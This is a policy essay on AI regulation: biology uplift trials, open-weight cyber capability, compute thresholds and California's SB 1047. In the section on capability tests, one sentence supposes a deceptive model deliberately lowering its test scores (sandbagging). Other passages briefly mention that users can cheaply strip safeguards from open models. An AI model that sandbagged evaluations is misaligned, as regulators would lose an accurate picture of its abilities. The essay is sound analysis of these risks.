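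In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All the participants worked in a laboratory four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without teachers or written protocols. The core of the trial was a sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that gene therapists use to deliver DNA. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

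*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions of the outcome by 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Most of them expected AI to help a lot.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
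| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups practically equal, so the trial does not suggest that AI hinders people. It also does not show that AI is useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

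In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. Other measures point towards modest help. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate, and it finished growing cells about six days sooner. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text for showing how to handle cells.

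AI helps novices far more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours to solve them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But someone with a feasible protocol still has to carry it out, and only nine of the 153 people in the laboratory trial completed the core sequence, even with equipment and materials provided.

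The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Many participants were also poor at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and buy the materials, both of which the researchers provided to participants.

The trial also provides little evidence about experts. A forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come sooner. This is plausible, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. If it is right, the danger is also harder to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and took part in the trial, expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to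 recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

Anthropic tightened its safeguards without waiting for such studies. Zhang and colleagues report that in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, and that partly for this reason the company placed the model under ASL-3, a stricter level of its safety rules. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to the same model, and AI made no significant difference there. Anthropic's decision is therefore stronger evidence that it could not rule out the danger than that the danger was real. A closed developer loses relatively little by acting on weak evidence, because it can relax its safeguards later, but once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer add safeguards that turn out to be needed.

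### What open models add to a cyber attack

Long before language models, attackers had powerful tools such as fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find the ones that break it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to finding software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They stated that their judgment assumed defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

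Defenders who can use the best closed models still have a head start over attackers who use open-weight models, but it is shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in 2026 tests, two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so an attacker can afford more attempts.

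When the frontier moves quickly, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them.

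These tests measure what a model can do in a controlled setting, but not how much it helps a human attacker, which the laboratory trial measured for biology, or how many attacks take place. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company, but OpenAI had not published the weights of the models involved, so a limit on open weights would not have prevented it. The evidence that open models are capable is thus better for cyber attacks than for biological ones, but there is still little evidence that they have added to the harm.

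### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen society's defences instead of restricting models. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A scammer and a marketer may ask for the same persuasive email, so a model that refuses the scammer will also refuse the marketer. Email filters and browser warnings protect people no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise try to stop biological attacks when an attacker has to buy DNA, materials and equipment.

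They also think that nonproliferation would fail. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. To keep a capability scarce, a government might have to restrict open weights, then paid access to closed models, and eventually published research. A society that relied on these restrictions would be very vulnerable if someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

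The internet's history gives some support to opponents of these limits. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, releasing fixes faster and building safer browsers, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Anyone could download a fuzzer, a tool for finding software flaws, but defenders gained more from fuzzers because they had fuller access to their own systems.

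In their 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it has the three features listed earlier as raising the burden of proof. A ban on powerful open models would have two of them, because it would take effect before any harm occurred and would restrict a developer because someone else might misuse the model. It would also have the third, bypassing normal lawmaking, if a president imposed it by executive order, but not if Congress passed it.

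Their main precedent is encryption. American officials feared that it would help criminals hide from the police, so the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. After the government gave up, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

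The encryption precedent shows that officials can fixate on a technology's criminal uses and miss much larger benefits, but it is a poorer guide to biological weapons. Encryption mostly protects its users, and officials feared that it would make some crimes harder to investigate. If a published model helped someone start a pandemic, the government could not undo the damage by changing its policy. A closer comparison is Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1995 proposal, after the Oklahoma City bombing, to criminalise all bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. That requirement protects ordinary publishers, but it would also protect a developer who releases a dangerous model without knowing who will misuse it.

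### Whether a delay is worth buying

One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that defences take time to build, and they agree. They describe schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended, call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and blame a political system in which too many people can block action. But if governments are that slow, a country that rejects limits on models may go for years with neither limits nor adequate defences. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the delay gained from limits achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare. This is a good reason to combine limits with spending on defences, but it does not show that the delay is useless.

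Some attacks are also easier to carry out than to defend against, because an intruder needs to find only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. In software, the defender can partly make up for this by sending a fix to millions of machines overnight. Nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly, so past resilience against computer worms is weak evidence that we could withstand a pandemic. Resilience against biological attacks depends on stopping the attacker early. Screening DNA orders could do that, but only if attackers cannot buy from a supplier that does not screen.

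Advocates of limits can also argue that a delay of a few months is worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run", and they see some merit in testing models before release so that defenders have time to prepare. Both sides could therefore accept a short delay for an unusually dangerous model, though they would still disagree about permanent restrictions.

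The survey by Parry and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a delay might reduce risk. They asked for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecaster said 0.3% before learning the trial's results and 0.2% afterward. Asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster said 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded.

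Suppose publishing a model with that much ability would cause the whole increase of 0.4 percentage points a year, and an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage. Delaying publication by six months would then prevent about $2 billion of expected damage, and more if governments improved DNA screening in the meantime. That benefit would have to be weighed against the loss to every hospital, company and scientist that would have used the model during those six months. The $2 billion estimate is probably too high for the risk from publication alone, because attackers might get similar help from closed models. It could also be too low, because a pandemic can do far more than $1 trillion of damage.

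The calculation assumes that the delay would work, but an American law might not achieve one. Chinese companies built GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The United States could stop its own companies from publishing comparable models, but attackers could download the Chinese ones. So *r* in the earlier inequality, the share of the danger that the measure removes, would be close to zero for any capability that foreign open models already have. A limit could do more good when an American company was about to publish a model far more capable than those. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes a related approach and reserves the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed models.

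Developers may also be able to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open protein models, though further training by users might undo the protection.

On present evidence, a general ban on powerful open-weight models is not justified. Nobody has shown that they add much to the danger of biological attacks, and a national ban would miss several of the leading models. There is a better case for requiring developers to test their most capable models before publishing them, with the modifications an attacker could make. The developer of a closed model can release it, wait for the results of a trial and then tighten the safeguards. METR proposes to run trials about twice a year on that basis, but warns that the approach does not work for releases that cannot be reversed. Open models have to be tested before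 release because their developers cannot withdraw them afterward.

### Which results would settle it

Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, so their trial could not measure how much danger comes from publishing weights. A trial to measure that would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the best closed model in its public version, and one with the best open model without its safeguards. The gap between the last two may be small, since almost 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from AI models despite their safeguards.

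If 25% of the open-model group completed the core sequence and only 5% of the other two groups did, governments would have a strong reason to stop the publication of models that capable. A trial with groups about as large as the first trial's would probably detect such a difference. If the closed-model group did as well as the open-model group, limits on open weights would achieve little, and governments should improve DNA screening and the safeguards on closed models instead.

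The critics would be largely right about novices if all three groups had similar success rates with current models. Establishing this would take a much larger trial, with about 450 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At the same cost per person, three groups of 450 would cost about $17 million, but the actual total would probably be lower because most of the costs do not depend on the number of participants. A separate trial would be needed to test whether trained biologists gain more than novices do.

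AISI already measures how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. To judge whether limits on open models would help prevent cyber attacks, governments also need to know how long hospitals, power companies and other poorly defended organisations take to fix the flaws that closed models find. Limits would help most if these organisations need slightly longer than the present gap of four to seven months. If they need only three months, limits would add little. If they need two years, a delay of a few months would not protect them, and money for better defences would do more good.

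## Rules triggered by training compute

A law that makes developers test their most capable models before release has to specify how to identify those models. Legislators have mostly used training compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step.

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be more direct than one triggered by training compute, but it would often apply too late to make developers guard the weights against theft during training.

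Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why compute is more practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. The company that supplies the computers can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. More compute also tends to make a model more capable. Because compute is expensive, a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million.

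President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first training-compute threshold to take effect, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and report their security measures and test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but California and New York also chose 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo 2026). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings additional duties.

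### Working out a model's compute

The standard estimate of training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

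Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a July 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Austria's regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to *Neu*, an article in a German technology magazine.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, is a "mixture of experts" model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who multiplied by all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model above the EU's threshold. The lower figure is right, because the higher one includes operations the computers never performed. But Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds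 as a Governance Strategy* that no law specified how to count the compute used by such models.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| EU transparency and copyright duties (general-purpose models, from about 10^23) | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties to test for and reduce systemic risk, report incidents and secure the model (10^25) | Yes | No, unless the European Commission designates it |
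| Duties under the revoked US order (10^26) | No | No |
| California's and New York's thresholds (10^26) | Below | Below |

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it tried, with less than a tenth of the training compute. The EU's threshold would therefore put heavier duties on Llama, the weaker model by that measure.

Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for the leading closed models, because the developers do not publish the inputs it needs. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, they are well above every threshold in the table.

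### Why compute is a poor guide to danger

Hooker thinks thresholds like these are likely to fail. She led a research group at Cohere, an AI developer that had a commercial interest in how AI was regulated and published a policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, based on her essay. But much of her evidence is public, so readers can check it. On one leaderboard for open models, for example, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

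Some of her comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts, which are not the same as compute. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than training one with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for her view because it did more with less compute, not just fewer parameters.

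*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Developers could therefore match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^25 FLOP after about two years at the lowest estimate, or in under seven months at the highest.

Distillation is another way to get more ability from less training. A developer has a large model generate answers and trains a smaller one on them, so the smaller model benefits from computation that may not count toward its own total. The size of this loophole depends on the wording of the law. Under the EU's AI Act, the total should include computation used to generate synthetic training data, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

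Developers and users can also use more computation when a model runs, by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including these, can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. For DeepSeek-V3, even the low end of that range would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold. There are limits to how much extra running computation can help, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model of GPT-4's ability could make good use of 100,000 times its usual amount.

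No existing threshold counts the computation a model uses when it runs, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Counting it would be difficult because the total depends on the user. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a student's question and above it when a company leaves it working on a problem for a week.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to help all models without letting smaller ones leap ahead of much larger ones. GPT-5 is evidence against that. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than its predecessor, though it was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. Had OpenAI kept to its earlier pattern of growth, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

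The reason was a change in post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Developers previously used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to teach reasoning that let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $22 million of training could then match the performance that had previously required $202 million.

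Epoch AI expected this shortcut to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon require a lot of compute too. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models fits that prediction, though it is a rough number from an opponent of the lower threshold.

A compute threshold can be in the wrong place for years, even if it is meant as a temporary shortcut. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered most of the best models of that period. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would have covered any that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4.

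### What a first filter can do

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They reply that it should be used only to select models for a closer look. Tests would then determine what precautions each model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, such as whether a developer may release a model.

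This is a good answer to the complaint that harmless models will exceed the threshold. Their developers have to pay for some tests, and under the EU's law they can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes, in discussing distilled models, that the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. This is only a partial remedy, because officials first have to notice that the model is dangerous.

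Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds because new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. GPT-5 shows that the most capable model is not always the one trained with the most compute. But a threshold can still work as a filter if the most capable models exceed it, even if their ranking by capability differs from their ranking by compute. The EU's threshold has captured the most capable models much more reliably than the 10^26 threshold has.

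### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and companies train more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Bertuzzi reports that France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). The European Commission can raise it on its own authority, and LexisNexis reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

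*The Closing Window* argues instead that if better algorithms let developers train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute, governments have to lower the threshold so that the rules still cover it.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A government that worries about a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient. But lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that frontier abilities will be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. No agency could inspect everyone who owns a personal computer. If the government instead wants early warning of new abilities, the threshold should rise with the frontier. This is more achievable, and would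 give governments several months to strengthen defences such as DNA screening before a new ability spreads.

Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models. Heim and Koessler mention instead a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 for that model is right, the threshold would now be 10^26. But one company's enormous training run could raise the threshold and free its rivals from their duties, although their models would be no safer than before.

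Sacks made his estimate while objecting to a proposed 10^25 threshold for federal law, which he said would burden small developers and help better-funded laboratories. His concern about who would be covered is reasonable. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of those better-funded laboratories, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. A dollar buys about twice as much computing every two years, so a run that cost $7 million in 2024 might now cost about $3 million.

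The burden depends on the duties the threshold triggers. Suppose it triggers only a round of tests costing $1 million per model. On the forecast for 2028, a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 would cover 84 more models and cost an extra $84 million. That would be worth paying if the extra tests reduced the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than about one in 12,000. But a $1 million bill would be a much heavier burden for a start-up that spends $3 million on training than for OpenAI, so a government could reasonably pay for the tests.

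### Other triggers

A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects small firms better than a compute threshold does. But it could miss a start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a frontier model before it sells anything, and it could cover a supermarket chain with a simple chatbot. California therefore combines the two, applying its heaviest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million.

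Capability tests measure what governments want to know more directly than training compute does. Heim and Koessler reject them as a first filter because they are expensive and require a finished or partly trained model. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. Developers can choose tests that suit them, and a developer or a deceptive model might deliberately lower the score, which researchers call sandbagging. These problems also make the tests less useful as a second filter, but at that stage a regulator can at least concentrate its experts on a few dozen models.

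A law could also regulate companies rather than models, for example any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. This would avoid disputes about whether GPT-5 is covered. The final training run is also a small part of what a frontier company does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and says that most of its computing that year went to experiments. Company-level rules could cover those experiments and the internal use of unreleased models, such as the ones involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

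Research spending therefore seems a better trigger for duties that concern a company's conduct, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, and for covering a small company that trains a very large model. Neither trigger would cover a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply.

### How to tell whether a threshold is misdirected

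A threshold is misdirected if many dangerous models fall below it and many harmless ones fall above it. The revoked US order provides small examples of both errors. Its threshold for biological models was 10^23 FLOP, and Hooker reports that one model exceeded it sixfold without appearing clearly riskier than earlier ones. Meta's Galactica could work with biological sequences but probably did not count as a biological model, because most of its training data was not biological. A developer could have deliberately kept biological data below half of the total so that its model faced only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

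Governments could measure these errors by giving the same tests to models above the threshold and to a sample of those below it. If they found dangerous abilities in 10 of 50 models above the threshold and in 1 of 50 below it, the threshold would be a useful filter, even though the developers of the other 40 had paid for tests that found nothing. If they found 5 in each group, the threshold would be no better than choosing models at random. AISI, the British institute, could start with open models, because it already tests them and their developers often publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate training compute.

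It would also help to know how much compute Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4, a closed model that the company put under stricter safeguards partly because of its results on biological tests. If the figure was below 10^26 FLOP, a filter at that level would have missed a model that its own developer thought might be dangerous.

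## California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly imposed legal safety duties on frontier AI developers. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Both sides made claims about the bill that its text does not support. Wiener amended it repeatedly, so some claims were accurate for one draft but not the next.

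### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

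Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, apart from trade secrets and details that could endanger the public. Before releasing the model or using it internally for much besides training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

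Critical harm meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately or recklessly
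- other harms of similar severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple version of the marginal-risk test. Harm could still have counted if a model had pieced together obscure virology papers for an amateur.

The bill would have let the attorney general fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation hurt someone, damaged or stole property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could have sought damages or a court order without meeting any of these conditions.

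The bill would have forbidden developers to stop employees from taking their concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. This protection would have covered warnings about a developer's smaller models and about dangers that didn't involve breaking the law.

### What changed in August

Wiener made the last major amendments on August 15, after talks with the industry. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The table compares the final text with the July 3 draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

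| | Draft of July 3 | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Statement of compliance | To a new Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | To the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
| Fines | For any violation from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
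| Court-ordered shutdown or deletion of a model | Named as a remedy after harm or an imminent threat | Not named, though courts could still issue orders |
| Ability to shut down | "A covered model", whoever controls it | Only models the developer controls |
| Duties for fine-tuning | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million |
| Public price list for access to the model | Required | Dropped |

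Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the new condition on fines the most significant change and reports that Anthropic had asked for it. The attorney general could no longer fine a company merely for having no safety protocol. But Brookings overstates the change by claiming that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The condition applied only to fines, not other remedies, and much smaller harms were enough to meet it.

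Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

### Prison, start-ups and open models

Y Combinator, the start-up incubator, organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The claim was false even for the drafts that mentioned perjury, because under California law a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be untrue. An honest forecast that turned out wrong would not have counted.

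In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the narrower claim that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new agency could go to jail. Under earlier drafts of the bill, this was true if the developer lied deliberately. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that executives would have to swear to vague estimates of risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the reports less informative. The complaint was reasonable, and Wiener removed the perjury clause two weeks later.

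The claim that the bill would crush start-ups was most justified in the spring. The April 16 draft had no $100 million minimum, and it covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As algorithms improved, that rule would have applied to smaller and smaller companies, although a developer could claim an exemption for a model that clearly lacked dangerous abilities.

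By July the bill had the $100 million minimum, and Andreessen Horowitz's arguments had become weaker. The firm pointed out that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the minimum applied to the cost of training one model, not to a company's funding. The firm also warned that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Those models had used that much compute for their whole training, while the threshold counted only compute spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

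Andreessen Horowitz was right about one gap in the July draft, which would have let the new agency lower the fine-tuning threshold as far as it liked from 2027. The final bill prevented this by setting a $10 million minimum. Very few start-ups would then have had any duties, though some could still have suffered indirectly if a court had ordered the shutdown of a model they had built their product on.

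Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would end open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off downloaded copies. The July draft left unclear whether the requirement covered those copies, since it applied to "a covered model" without mentioning control. The final text limited the requirement to models under the developer's control, so the objection no longer held.

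Open models would still have faced a heavier burden than closed ones. A developer would have had to consider how other people might modify its model, and Brookings notes that users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company might reasonably have offered it through a monitored service but not published its weights. The bill would therefore have restricted open release of the most dangerous models without affecting nearly all existing open models.

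Even the final text was unclear about modified copies of a model. Read literally, its definition of a "derivative" included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That looks like a drafting error, since fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards costs almost nothing.

### Whether developers would answer for users' crimes

Y Combinator also wrote that responsibility for misuse should rest with "those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", as quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). Y Combinator was right that the attorney general could have made a developer pay after a user committed a crime, but only if the developer had failed to take reasonable care or had broken another part of the bill. The crime would also have counted under the bill only if the model had materially helped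 the user commit it.

Courts sometimes hold companies liable for failing to guard against someone else's crime. If a hotel neglects its locks and a guest is attacked as a result, the hotel can be liable, and the attacker still goes to prison. The objection to holding developers liable for misuse is stronger when they cannot foresee it, but the reasonable-care standard already takes that into account.

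### Where supporters overstated their case

On July 1, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The draft published two days later allowed fines for any violation from 2026, even if no one had been harmed. He also wrote that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development, ignoring the heavier burden it placed on open release.

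Both sides were careless about where the bill would apply. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers could escape it by leaving California, and Wiener replied that it covered any developer doing business in the state. The bill contained no clause to that effect, so the courts would have had to decide.

Salib (2025) defended the bill in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, arguing that it imposed no particular safety measure and capped penalties at a level unlikely to ruin a company. Developers could choose most of their own tests and safeguards, but the bill required a way to shut the model down, an annual audit and cybersecurity protections. It capped fines but not damages.

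Salib's main argument is better. Critics complained that the bill's terms were vague, that the state lacked the resources to enforce it, and that small companies would find it harder to comply. As he points out, people could say the same of almost any law. Someone who accepts the danger but rejects a bill on these grounds should be able to describe a better one and explain why a legislature would pass it.

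### Newsom's veto, and whether to regulate models or uses

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and rejected the view that the state had no role. He gave three main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he announced a study of the risks led by academics including Li.

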